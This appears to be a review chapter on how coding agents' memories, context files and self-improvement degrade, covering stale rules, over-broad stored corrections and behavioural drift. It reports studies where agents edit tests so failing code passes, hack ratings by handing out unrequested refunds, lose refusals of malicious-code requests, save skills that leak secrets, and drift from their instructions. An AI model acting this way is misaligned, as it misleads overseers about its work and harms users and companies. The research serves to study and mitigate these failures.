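For a coding agent, running tests can be more reliable than asking for an opinion, depending on who wrote the tests. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) let agents spend ten rounds editing a program that plays an Atari game, along with its tests. They tried seven models on five games. In all 35 cases the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agent's own tests, but 15 of the programs scored worse in the game than random play.

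Some agents never found a good strategy, while others found one and then lost it. In one run of the game Breakout, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a program that scored 17.6. Its later changes lowered the score to 7.5 and then raised it to 18.1, but the final version scored 12.2. Almost all of the model's own tests passed throughout.

Guo and colleagues then added a hidden test that compared each new program with the current one and told the agent only whether the new one was accepted. Final Breakout scores improved for all six models. In a smaller comparison, where every method had the same number of attempts, the average score was 7.7 without protection and 15.4 with the hidden test. It was 13.9 when the system used the agent's own tests to accept or reject each new program and kept the old one after a rejection. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from rejecting changes and keeping what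 worked, even with an imperfect test. Software projects also usually have some tests that the agent didn't write, although an agent with permission to edit them can still learn to make them pass by changing the tests instead of fixing the code.

### How far a correction reaches

Even a human correction can mislead later sessions. The person knows what she wants, but she rarely says where else the correction should apply.

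Imagine a project that includes a copy of someone else's code for turning titles into web addresses. The original authors have deliberately changed how it works, but the project's own test still expects the old behaviour. The test fails, the agent starts editing the copied code, and the developer says, "Leave that alone and update the test." She is right. The agent could store her correction in at least four ways:

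- **This file:** the test for web addresses was out of date.
- **This project:** when copied code changes on purpose, update the project's tests to match.
- **This person:** she would rather change a test than change code.
- **Always:** when a test and the code disagree, change the test.

A week later, a test of how long the project keeps its records fails. The code returns 0 days for an unlisted type of record, but the documentation specifies 3,650. If the agent stored either of the first two lessons, it has no reason to change this test and should report the bug. If the agent stored the last one, it changes the test's expected value to 0. All the tests then pass, and the project may delete records that it should keep for ten years. The third lesson could lead to the same edit because it doesn't include when her preference applies.

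The developer's remark is invented, but both pieces of code come from *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's experiment, agents repaired out-of-date tests for code they weren't allowed to edit. Nobody told the agents to change the tests, but they often wrote down a procedure like the fourth lesson. In later sessions, these notes led them to weaken correct tests that had caught real faults.

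Liang and colleagues describe the problem with three sets of situations: sc(H), where the original events justify the lesson; sc(m), which the stored note says it covers; and sc_π(m), where the agent acts on the note. A note is too broad if sc(m) includes any situation outside sc(H), as the "always" note does. Better wording fixes this, but it doesn't stop an agent from applying a carefully worded note too widely, in which case sc_π(m) extends beyond sc(m).

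They also rated 599 notes that agents wrote after users told them to stop asking for confirmation during small chores. They judged 93% of the notes to be broader than the instruction, by an average of about two steps on a five-level scale. That figure depends on a narrow reading of what the users meant. One user said "you don't need to keep asking me", which a human assistant might well have taken as a general request.

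The same mistake can happen with preferences as well as permissions. *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark of agent memory, gives the example of a user who asks once for a snippet in ANSI C, a standard version of the C language. The agent then stores a preference for ANSI C in every C example. *HabitusMem* (2026) points out that if a stored entry doesn't say when it applies, an agent in a later session can't tell a passing instruction from a lasting preference. With shared memory, an agent may also apply one person's valid preference to other people, a risk that *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes.

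An agent can also store too little. If it treats every correction as applying only to the current file, the developer will have to repeat herself. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that some corrections express general expectations and others belong to a particular project, so the agent has to tell them apart. Researchers are building software to do this, but tests of stored preferences may reward agents for following preferences they should set aside. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), these tests score how faithfully an agent follows a preference, and none gives credit for correctly setting one aside.

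### Where retained experience helped

Even an accurate note can hinder an agent. In *From Knowledge to Noise*, Lindenbauer, Groh and Schütze (2025) gave an existing coding agent, AutoCodeRover, a memory drawn from 236 successful attempts at earlier issues. The original agent solved 42% of 45 new issues, while five versions with different kinds of stored experience solved between 31% and 40%. The gaps were one to five issues, so the smallest could easily be chance, but no version with memory beat the original.

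Lindenbauer and colleagues examined two of the failures. In one, the agent opened the right function but then turned to another named `clean`. Its memory included advice about keeping part of a web address "clean", and when they deleted that item, the agent solved the issue. In the other, the agent failed to search for a name written in capitals in the bug report. They added the line "GRANDMA LIKES PASTA" to its memory, and the agent succeeded. They suspect that a memory with no names in capitals had steered the agent towards lower-case ones. Two such repairs are only suggestive, because a model can give different results on a second try. The agent also ran on GPT-4o, a much older model than the one Treude and Baltes used.

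The system in that study loaded all its memory items at the start of every task, whether or not they were relevant. Lindenbauer and colleagues contrast this with work by Su and colleagues, who at each step picked out relevant pieces of earlier attempts and got strong results on the same family of benchmarks. Lindenbauer and colleagues also note that their method had helped earlier agents with question answering, online shopping and simulated household tasks, which are simpler than fixing software.

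In the other successes, too, the lessons fit the later sessions, were checked against evidence, or had a stated scope. The `bin/test` line described a tool that every SymPy session needed, and the useful Astropy list happened to match the failures that occurred. The database agent improved most when its grades considered the results of running the queries. GitHub's Copilot is instructed to check stored facts against the code, and users merged more of its pull requests when it had memory. TellOnce gives each learned rule an explicit scope, and it improved the quality of later coding work.

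So experience seems to help when it concerns something that will come up again, is supported by evidence beyond the agent's own opinion, and reaches the agent at the right moment. None of these studies varied those features one at a time, and they used different agents and tasks, so we can't say which matters most. In *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026), a purely conservative policy that refused nearly every change also fell short, because an agent has to accept some changes to pick up reusable rules. Even a well-chosen rule may become outdated; for example, the `bin/test` line would start to mislead agents if SymPy's developers replaced their test runner.

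## How learned rules go out of date and pile up

A stale rule was right when someone wrote it but is now wrong because the project has changed. A context file can also get worse while every line in it stays true, because people and agents keep adding lines and seldom remove any. People often call both processes drift, but they need different remedies. Comparing each rule with the project can reveal stale ones, but it won't shorten a file of 300 correct rules.

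A rule can also become unnecessary when the model changes. Suppose a later version of Claude always looks for a project's own test runner before trying pytest. The line about SymPy's `bin/test` would still be true, but it would no longer affect what the agent does. Comparing the line with SymPy's code wouldn't reveal this, so someone would have to run the agent without the line.

### When the project changes and the rule doesn't

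Rules that describe a particular project change more often than general advice. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,540 rule changes in 83 open-source projects built with AI-based editors such as Cursor. The number of changes to business logic rules, including additions, equalled 39% of the number of rules in that category. For rules about logging or performance, the figure was 7%.

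Developers repair some stale rules. Of the 504 changes whose reasons the researchers classified, 93 updated a rule to match code that had changed, for example after a reorganisation or an upgrade. The histories don't show how many stale rules the developers missed.

For 160 changes, Cai and colleagues also checked how well the project followed the rule in the five commits before and after. Average compliance rose from 49% before the change to 72% after it. Compliance peaked at 76% in the commit that changed the rule, then fell to about 65% four or five commits later. They suggest that outdated rules and a more crowded context window explain the decline, but they tested neither. The peak may be partly due to developers editing the rule and the matching code together.

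An agent might notice for itself that a note no longer holds. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 everyday scenarios. In the main example, a user says she cycles to work every day, then mentions months later that she has just broken her leg. She never says she has stopped cycling, but a sensible assistant would no longer plan her commute by bike.

Each scenario comes with three requests. The first asks directly whether the old fact still holds. The second assumes it does, for example by asking for a maintenance plan for the bike she rides every day. The third depends on the fact without mentioning it, for example by asking for a commuting plan for the week. The best model handled 55.2% of requests correctly. Models often retrieved the new information but failed to act on it, and often accepted the outdated assumption in a request.

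None of the scenarios involved programming, so the 55.2% doesn't measure how often a coding agent would go wrong. A coding agent can also check the repository. If the pnpm project from earlier moved to Bun, another package manager, the agent could see that the lock file had changed. It might still write pnpm instructions in the setup guide if a developer absent-mindedly asked for them. A second note, about storing pnpm's downloads on the build server, would also be out of date, although nobody had mentioned the build server. Chao and colleagues consider this kind of effect harder to detect, because nobody states the link between the two facts.

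Searching memory by relevance doesn't filter out stale notes. As *PACMI* (2026) points out, a stale memory can remain highly relevant, and the pnpm note would match a request to install a library just as well after the move to Bun. How often agents use a note is also a poor guide to whether it is still correct. Copilot's policy of deleting memories that go unused for 28 days would remove a correct note about renewing a certificate once a year and could keep a wrong one that agents used every day.

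### Why old instructions survive

In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) tracked individual instructions through the histories of 1,867 GitHub repositories. Software split each version of a context file into single instructions and matched them with those in the next version, allowing for small changes in wording. An instruction with no match counted as removed. On a hand-labelled sample, the software made no false matches and missed about 7% of the true ones.

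The number of instructions in the median file grew by about 19%. The average increase was 226% because some files grew far more than most. Instructions increased in 64% of the repositories with more than one version and decreased in 27%.

People rarely remove instructions one at a time. About two thirds of the removals came from rewrites that cut at least three quarters of a file's instructions in one commit. The files then started growing again. Among 52 files with enough history before and after their first rewrite, the median instruction count grew by 4.8% per commit after the rewrite, up from 2.8% before it.

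Outside these rewrites, the longer an instruction had been in a file, the less likely anyone was to delete it. Chakrabarti describes this with

h(a) = s·e^(−ba)

where h(a) is the chance that an instruction that has survived so far disappears at age a, measured in commits to the file. The estimates are s = 0.072 and b = 0.222. An instruction has a 5.8% chance of deletion at age 1 and a 0.8% chance at age 10. Multiplying the chances of survival, 1 − h(a), over all ages gives 74.5%. On this model, about three quarters of all instructions stay until someone rewrites the whole file. That figure is an extrapolation, and it depends on the shape of the curve. A different curve, under which every instruction eventually goes, fitted the data less well.

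Chakrabarti attributes this to people forgetting why they added an instruction. Adding one is easy, but deleting one might bring back the failure it was meant to prevent, and nobody can tell whether it will without knowing why the instruction was added. Only 0.9% of the instructions contained a phrase such as "because" or "so that".

If the reason for an instruction has been lost, a developer could remove the instruction and test whether it is still needed. But two instructions may prevent the same failure, in which case removing either one seems harmless and removing both brings the failure back. Ruling out every such combination among n instructions could take 2ⁿ tests in the worst case, or about 550 billion for the median file's 39 instructions. Removing one instruction at a time would take only 39 tests and would still tell a developer a lot.

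The explanation also fits the finding that people deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's. Chakrabarti also argues that staleness can't explain the pattern, because stale instructions should become more likely to be deleted as they age. This shows that staleness doesn't drive deletion, but old instructions may still be wrong. A developer who has forgotten why a rule exists may also fail to notice that it no longer applies.

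In an experiment, a model maintained a list of instructions for 51 rounds while getting only partial feedback about what the tasks required. The final list was 1.4% longer than a reference list when the model could attach a comment to each instruction recording the failure behind it, and 211% longer when it couldn't. Both lists met 44% of the hidden requirements. The tasks needed only two or three instructions and never changed, so the experiment supports recording reasons but doesn't show how well this would work in a project that keeps changing.

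### How developers add to their rules

Cai and colleagues also surveyed 99 developers, and 78% said they changed rules to correct the AI's errors. In the project histories, corrections made up only 6% of the classified changes. The researchers attribute the gap to how well people remember frustration. But the two figures also measure different things. Respondents could choose several reasons, so a developer who made one correction and 20 other changes could still have chosen correction as a reason.

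When developers corrected an error, they usually added a rule. Of the 32 corrections, 22 were additions, seven were edits and three were deletions. Only nine of the 504 changes cleared out obsolete or redundant rules. Aggarwal and Ghalaty's loop at Microsoft has the same imbalance, with a step for adding a rule after a code review but none for removing one.

dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, looked for signs of poor upkeep in the context files of 100 popular repositories. They took their list of six problems from 14 articles, mostly by practitioners and companies. Of the 100 files, 62 repeated rules that automatic style checkers already enforce, 42 were too long, and 35 had specialised instructions that would be better in a skill. Their list also includes files that nobody has revised since the `/init` command generated them, and files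 with contradictory instructions. Contradictions tended to occur in files that were also too long.

The length limit was 200 lines, in line with Anthropic's advice. The 42% is therefore the share of projects that exceed the recommended length, and it doesn't show that their agents perform worse.

### Whether long or contradictory files weaken compliance

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested the advice in 1,650 Claude Code sessions. An instruction in CLAUDE.md required the agent to begin every function it wrote or modified with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit. The rest of the file was realistic padding. Without the instruction, the agent never wrote the comment.

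The length of the file made no detectable difference. Functions had the comment 60% of the time with a 25-line file, 65% with 100 lines, 68% with 250 and 64% with 500. In some sessions, AGENTS.md also had a contradictory instruction against putting ordinary comments inside functions. Compliance was 64.1% in those sessions and 63.7% in the others. A Bayesian analysis favoured no effect by about ten to one for length and 19 to one for the contradiction.

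These results count against the idea that agents obey a rule less because the file around it has grown, at least up to 500 lines. They aren't conclusive, since the experiment had only a 70% chance of detecting a ten-point difference due to length. Agents also had to follow just one simple, easily checked rule, while a developer with 100 rules wants the agent to follow all the relevant ones at once.

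The contradiction was also mild, because an agent could reasonably read the audit comment as a specific exception to a general preference for tidy functions. McMillan acknowledges that a more direct conflict might matter. The experiment used only Anthropic's models, and it didn't cover notes that agents write for themselves.

Compliance did vary with the task. It was 45% when the agent refactored a sidebar and 71% when it built an analytics page. On average, the odds of compliance also fell by 5.6% with each additional function in a session, although one task showed no overall decline and McMillan noticed the pattern only during the analysis. So an agent may fail to follow a rule even when the file is short and consistent.

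This experiment leaves the case against stale rules intact and may strengthen it. If a file's length doesn't weaken compliance, an agent is about as likely to follow a wrong rule in a 500-line file as in a 25-line one. Unnecessary rules also take time to follow, as the extra lint checks in Treude and Baltes's SymPy sessions probably did.

Chakrabarti's test on 11 real repositories also suggests that which instructions go matters more than how many. Two language models judged whether the agent's work satisfied an instruction, across 680 pairings of a task with an instruction:

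| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repository's own rewrite | 111 | 42.1% |
| After that rewrite | 27 | 37.5% |
| Pruned by a model without comments | 105 | 37.6% |
| Pruned by a model with reconstructed reasons | 92 | 44.2% |

The drastic rewrites did worse than the original long files, while careful pruning did slightly better. These results come from a single run on a few repositories, so the smaller differences may not replicate.

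### Six weeks in one person's repository

The studies of public repositories show how files change but provide little information about the failures behind each rule. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, recorded both the changes and the failures in a private repository from 4 September to 15 October 2026. The repository holds documents about job applications, language learning and personal administration, along with some small Python scripts. Three agent tools worked on it under shared rules. Any mistake that might recur had to lead to a written rule or an executable check, and the owner approved each change to the rules. The repository had no routine for retiring rules.

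The resulting ledger lists 118 failures. Two language models classified them, and the owner settled their disagreements. Stale documentation was the largest group, with 48 failures, followed by false statements by agents, with 20. Another six were destructive or risky actions. Of the fixes, 57 corrected a document or record, 38 added or changed code or settings, and 23 added or edited a written rule. The same kind of failure happened again after 39 of the fixes. After eight others, it did not recur for at least a week. For the remaining 71, it was too early to tell or the records contained no evidence.

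Most of the stale documentation in the ledger was found on one day, 14 October, when two audits of the whole repository found 38 stale statements, recorded as 35 failures. Without those 35 failures, stale documentation makes up 13 of the remaining 83, and false statements become the largest group.

Even so, new kinds of staleness had kept appearing before that day. On 24 September the owner added a check for files that need to change together. Then the documentation's counts of skills and scripts went out of date, and after that it referred to scripts that no longer existed. Each new check stopped the problem it was written for, but another kind appeared one to nine days later.

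The fixes also had side effects. A hook meant to stop dangerous commands blocked a harmless edit that only quoted one. The hook also blocked 13 of 19 commands to delete whole folders and all four attempts to overwrite the shared history by force. Another fix, a timer that kept copies of the repository up to date, sometimes caused conflicts in files while an agent was working on them.

Meanwhile, the rules piled up. The main AGENTS.md file grew from 916 words to 3,543 in two weeks, until the owner added a check that capped its size. By the end it was down to 1,435 words, but much of the text had moved into skills and rule files in subfolders. The total rule text grew from 4,921 words to a peak of 17,366. A manual clean-up cut it to 11,877, but it then grew to 15,122, about three times its starting size. A limit on one file, such as Anthropic's 200 lines, may therefore do little to limit the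 total.

### How much an automatic audit finds

Reading every document for stale statements is tedious, so the owner had a language model do it once a month. To measure how much this audit missed, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi ran it on a copy of the repository with 47 known stale statements. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found an average of 49.6% of them per run, and 30 of the 47 across its three runs combined. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 41% and the smaller Haiku 5.5 averaged 26%. All nine runs missed the same 12 statements. At least 93% of the findings in each run were correct.

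Even the figure of about half may be too high. An earlier audit by a language model had already found 22 of the 47 statements, so the test was weighted towards errors that such an audit can catch.

The audits were better at finding 20 errors planted for the test, and Sonnet found 80% of them. Many of these errors contradicted something else in the repository. For instance, all nine runs found every wrong schedule because the correct one was in another file. The runs did much worse when they had to compare a description with what a script does, catching six of 18 such errors. A coding agent's note that gives the wrong file path is therefore much easier to catch than one that misdescribes how the code behaves.

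### Testing whether a rule is still needed

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also replayed five old failures. For each one, Claude Sonnet 5.5 repeated the original task in two copies of the repository, one from just before the fix and one with only that fix added. There were three runs in each condition:

| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of skills left out of date | Check before each commit | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
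| Quoting a decision that a later entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Em dash in a cover letter | Check before each commit | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Git reset that destroys unsaved work | Hook | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Time estimates at least twice too long | Written rule | Agent declined | Agent declined |

The check on skill counts was still useful. Without it, the agent left old numbers elsewhere in the documentation every time it added a skill. When the check gave it an error message listing the wrong numbers, the agent corrected them. There were so few runs that chance alone would produce a result this clear about one time in ten.

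In the reversed decision case, the agent read the newest entry first whether or not it had the rule. Only this case tested whether a written rule was still needed. In the em dash case, both copies kept a written ban, so the replay could test only the additional check. In the reset case, the agent never tried the dangerous command, so the hook had nothing to block.

The time estimates produced no result with Sonnet 5.5 because the agent declined the task under another rule, which was to put off non-essential work when a deadline was close. The agent had taken the current date from the computer and the deadlines from an old copy of the repository, and concluded that the deadlines were close.

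The evidence that newer models no longer make these mistakes is weak. A failure that happened in half of all sessions would be absent from all three runs one time in eight. The original failures also involved other models and, in some cases, a different agent tool, so the model version wasn't the only thing that had changed.

Replays of the cover letter on more models weakly support the same conclusion. Two older Sonnet models used an em dash in two of 12 letters between them, while Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash used none in their 12. If the groups did not really differ, both letters with em dashes would still come from the older models about one time in four. The rule about time estimates may never have worked, since Sonnet 4.5 overestimated in two of three runs both with and without it.

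The 30 sessions replaying failures took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model made each rule necessary, and repeating the test without the rule when a new model arrives. This would show whether the rule still changes what the agent does, which neither an audit of the documents nor an expiry date can show.

The number of clean runs needed before removing a rule depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If the agent quotes an old decision, the owner can correct it and restore the rule. A destructive reset may happen only once in 100 sessions but wipe out a day's work, so three clean runs don't justify removing the hook. Testing rules by removing them one at a time can also mislead when another rule covers the same mistake, as the ban on em dashes did here. Chakrabarti advises keeping a person involved in deletions and not letting instructions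 that matter for safety be removed automatically.

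## How learning can change what an agent refuses, risks or aims at

Behavioural drift is a gradual, unplanned change in what an agent does, refuses or aims at. It can make an agent less safe even if all the agent's stored notes are accurate and up to date. Each note might describe a good way to finish some job, but together they could make the agent more willing to do any job, including one it would have refused a month earlier.

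Drift differs from a stale rule because it can occur without any stored sentence being false. A developer can correct the outdated line if the pnpm project moves to Bun, but there may be no line to correct when an agent has stopped asking before it deletes files. Drift also differs from an attack, in which somebody plants text to change the agent's behaviour. And it differs from an agent gradually departing from its instructions during one long session, because learned changes carry over into the next session.

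### Fewer refusals after ordinary repair work

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use the word "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes wrong in ways nobody intended. They studied four routes: the model's weights, its memory, its tools, and its workflow, meaning the order and division of the steps in a job. In their account, the designer of a self-improving agent looks for an update function f that achieves

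max_f Σ u(τ_i, r_i)

where τ_i is the trace of task i, r_i is the feedback, and u is a score that usually measures performance. Unless somebody adds safety to u, the agent gains nothing by refusing a harmful request or pausing before a risky step.

The memory test is the closest to everyday coding. Shao and colleagues ran SE-Agent, a research system for fixing software issues, on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark Treude and Baltes used, for three rounds and summarised the strategies it had tried. The researchers then gave it the 160 requests for malicious code from the RedCode-Gen benchmark, once without the strategies and once with them in the context window.

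Refusals fell from 159 of 160 requests (99.4%) to 87 (54.4%). The number of requests for which the agent produced harmful code rose from one to 33, and it neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining 40. The agent's weights did not change, and the strategies came from repairing ordinary bugs.

This effect is large, but it comes from one model and one memory system. The comparison agent had no extra text, so the test can't separate the effect of the lessons' content from the effect of a longer prompt.

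Shao and colleagues told the agent that its memories were "for reference only" and that it must decide for itself. After this warning was added, refusals rose to 66.9% and harmful successes fell to 13.1%. The warning recovered 20 of the 72 lost refusals, which is a useful gain from one instruction, but most of the problem remained.

### Weights and workflows

Shao and colleagues tested changes in weights using Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents coding tasks and trains on its attempts to solve them. All the models they tested gave fewer safe answers after this training. They repeated it on two smaller models, measuring safety every ten steps, and saw a gradual decline over 200 steps. Extra safety training raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before Absolute-Zero. A second system, which had trained itself to operate a computer, stopped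 avoiding phishing sites.

The workflow test involved no new knowledge. A search program called AFlow spent 20 rounds looking for the arrangement of steps that solved the most short programming problems. The winning workflow made three independent attempts at each problem, and a final step chose among them. With it, refusals on RedCode-Gen fell from 36.3% to 5.6% and harmful successes rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

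A reviewer would have had little reason to object to this workflow, but its final step tended to select the more detailed solution, which can do more damage when the request is for malware. In one case it selected code that communicated with an attacker's server instead of code that only printed a message.

Three attempts also give the agent three chances to comply. If the workflow refuses only when the agent refuses on all three attempts, and the attempts are independent, a refusal rate of 36.3% falls to 0.363³, or 4.8%. This is close to the measured 5.6%, but the explanation is rough because attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent. Adding a safety instruction to the final step raised the refusal rate to 13.1%.

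### The refund habit

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. It usually happens in training. Shao and colleagues describe a version that happens through an agent's memory while the agent is in use, which they call deployment-time reward hacking.

The main example is a customer service agent that remembers its past responses and the ratings they received. Customers who got refunds gave high ratings, so the agent starts offering refunds to people who haven't asked for one. They give high ratings too, which adds to the evidence in its memory that refunds work. Every entry is accurate, since refunds do please customers. But the company wanted the agent to solve customers' problems, and the agent is now giving away the company's money.

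To test for this, the researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each had a history of actions and feedback, followed by a new request. Seven models gave an unsafe response 71.8% of the time on average, and none did so without the history. In one medical case, an agent that had earned good feedback for being reassuring suggested deep breathing to someone who had been shot. The warning to treat memories as references lowered the average to 51.4%.

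The behaviour never occurred without memory, which is good evidence that the histories caused it. But the researchers wrote those histories to make a shortcut attractive, so we can't use the 71.8% rate to estimate how often real experience would have the same effect. None of the four fields is programming. A coding agent might learn a similar habit if a developer always approved work faster when its summary sounded confident, but the researchers didn't test that.

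In a longer simulation, the history built up by itself as one model handled 100 rounds of customer service. The researchers gave it ten test requests after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then suddenly became much less safe. The researchers found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Experience accumulates slowly, as the word "gradual" in the definition of drift suggests, but one well-received exception may be enough to change the behaviour.

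### Flawed tools that the agent keeps

An agent that saves its own tools can also save their security flaws. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first unpacks an archive and may save a tool for doing so. It then unpacks a second archive, which might contain a file path that leads outside the intended folder, towards a sensitive system file. The second task ended unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. Some of these failures came from a flaw in the tool, and others happened because the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

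The study did not compare these agents with ones that wrote a new tool for each task, so much of this figure may reflect how often models write insecure code anyway. But keeping the tool means that one mistake can affect many later sessions.

In another test, the researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular GitHub projects, making 371 samples, and asked agents to turn them into tools. The best of six models refused 7.3% of the time. This measures whether an agent can spot an attack, which is a different ability from resisting drift. A simple instruction also improved this ability much more than it improved resistance to drift. The same model refused 69% of the time when told to assess each project's safety first.

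### The same tests on newer models

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the memory and tool tests in version 1.5 of their risk report, published in February. They used 11 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are the average rates of unsafe responses in the memory test:

| Field | No memory | With memory | With memory and a warning |
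|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

In customer service, memory took most models from giving no unsafe responses to giving almost only unsafe ones, and the warning barely helped. The sales result is harder to interpret because models without memory already responded unsafely about half the time, whereas the 2025 test found no unsafe responses without memory. The warning also appeared to make two models less safe in sales, by 20 points each, but with about ten cases per field, that is a difference of only about two cases per model.

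Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any field, with or without memory, but it reused a tool unsafely in 40% of cases in the archive test and others like it. A safety reminder didn't change that rate. The same reminder cut the rate at which Claude accepted malicious GitHub projects from 86% to 3%, while Kimi-K2's rate only fell from 88% to 87%.

The same laboratory ran this replication and the original study, and several researchers worked on both, so the two aren't independent. The replication also left out the test of refusals by a coding agent. The evidence for the fall from 99.4% to 54.4% therefore still comes from a single 2025 model.

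Liu and colleagues also found a case where experience seemed to make agents safer. They let OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that can rewrite its own instruction file, spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tested each against 30 web pages with hidden malicious instructions. All four fell for fewer attacks than with the original file. The most vulnerable model went from 16 to ten, and the least vulnerable from one to none. Reading the forum may have made the agent more suspicious, since 34 of the 100 most popular posts discussed safety.

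### Why harmless experience can make an agent less cautious

In April 2026, a different team (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues) reported the same general effect in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They gave seven models memories of ordinary tasks, on websites and in a simulated household, and then asked them to do harmful things. In one set of comparisons, each model took three safety tests before and after gaining experience, and all 21 results were worse afterwards. On a set of harmful browser tasks, for example, GPT-4o's compliance rate rose from 37% to 50% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 23%. A model that resists the refund habit can evidently still drift in this way.

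They also ran a control that the coding test lacked, replacing the memories with extra system instructions of the same length. GPT-4o complied with 51% of the browser requests when it had memories from continuous learning, but only 38% with the extra instructions. For all five models in this comparison, compliance with the extra instructions stayed within about three points of the original rate. The content of the memories was therefore responsible for the change in compliance, at least in these settings.

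Zhao and colleagues then read cases where memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the memories described how to carry out actions. Some of these actions were risky in the wrong setting, such as lighting something in a house, while others were as general as opening a container and putting an object inside. A library of completed tasks has many examples of what to do next but few of when to stop. Having the agent retrieve more memories at once also made unsafe behaviour more common.

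Some responses became unsafe because the agent had become more competent, not less cautious. It had previously tried to do the harmful task but failed because its output was badly formatted, and memory fixed the formatting. This explained 39% of Claude's newly unsafe responses in the household test.

If memories of acting encourage an agent to act, memories of refusing might counter that effect. The researchers added experience from 50 harmful tasks to the agent's ordinary memories. When that experience included refusals, it largely prevented the rise in unsafe behaviour, but the agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks. A coding agent might similarly refuse to fix a login page because it remembers refusing to steal passwords.

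### When the experience was itself unsafe

Real experience won't always be harmless. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks Claude Code to set up a script that sends the project's local settings file, which may contain passwords, to an outside address whenever someone commits code. The user asks the agent to save this as the standard setup. Many tasks later, in a new session, somebody asks only for the standard scripts in a fresh copy of the project. The agent follows the saved skill and leaks the file.

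One study used 25 sequences of tasks to test whether skills an agent writes in one session can lead to harm in a later one. Each sequence mixed nine harmful tasks with nine related harmless ones, followed by three harmless tasks in a new session where only the skills remained. The study tested 21 combinations of four agents, including Claude Code and Codex, and six methods of turning experience into skills. All the agents used the same model, MiniMax-M2.7. All 21 combinations produced unsafe skills, 19 loaded an unsafe skill in the new session, and 15 did some harm there.

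On average, the agents did harm in 13.1% of the final tasks. When the researchers replaced the harmful tasks with harmless ones, this fell to 1.5%. Mao's figure is for harm done in response to an innocent request, while Zhao and colleagues measured compliance with a harmful one, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict. The 1.5% may also understate the risk. In a separate test of two combinations, the rate was already 16% before any harmful tasks, and it rose to 35.3% after three.

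This design lies between drift and attack. The researchers describe an attacker writing the harmful tasks, but a careless colleague could make the same request without meaning any harm, and the agent saves it in either case.

Mao and colleagues also tried checking skills both when the agent wrote them and when it loaded them. On OpenClaw, this cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 53.3% to 40.7%. With a version designed to preserve more of the useful parts of each skill, harm was 5.3% and the agent completed 52.0% of the tasks.

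A team that looked only at performance could easily miss the danger, because learning helped the agents complete more harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations and more harmful ones in 17. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes more generally that proof that an agent reuses what it learned shows where to test for safety, not that the agent is safe.

### Drift within a single session

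An agent can move away from its instructions without storing anything. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on a series of 12 programming requests within one project. An AGENTS.md file contained an instruction to favour one value over another, such as speed over security. In some runs, the code also contained comments arguing for the opposite. Each condition had ten runs, with the requests in random order.

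In one version, the agent's instructions were to skip a repeated login check because it slowed the program down, while comments in the code warned that skipping it was insecure. GPT-5 mini followed the instruction at first, but by the ninth request it was violating the instruction in every run. It hardly drifted when the researchers reversed the conflict, with instructions that required the check and comments that favoured speed. The asymmetry in the paper's title is that the models gave up an instruction more easily when it conflicted with a value that their training had presumably reinforced.

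GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 drifted towards privacy when told to keep personal data in its raw form. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted the other way, exporting data that it should have made anonymous. In the speed and security test, neither Haiku nor Grok drifted much.

Some of this drift is towards what a security-minded developer would want. But an agent that drops its instructions whenever a comment mentions security is easy to manipulate, since anyone who can edit the code can write such a comment. The experiment used small projects and somewhat artificial choices. Some of the violations that occurred without hostile comments may have been mistakes, because a second check found no sign that the agent meant to break the rule.

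The next session starts again from AGENTS.md, but the comments are still in the code, so the drift could recur. If the agent saved a note such as "this project always repeats the login check", it would carry its departure from the instructions into later sessions. Saebo and colleagues didn't test that.

### Learning from what users accept

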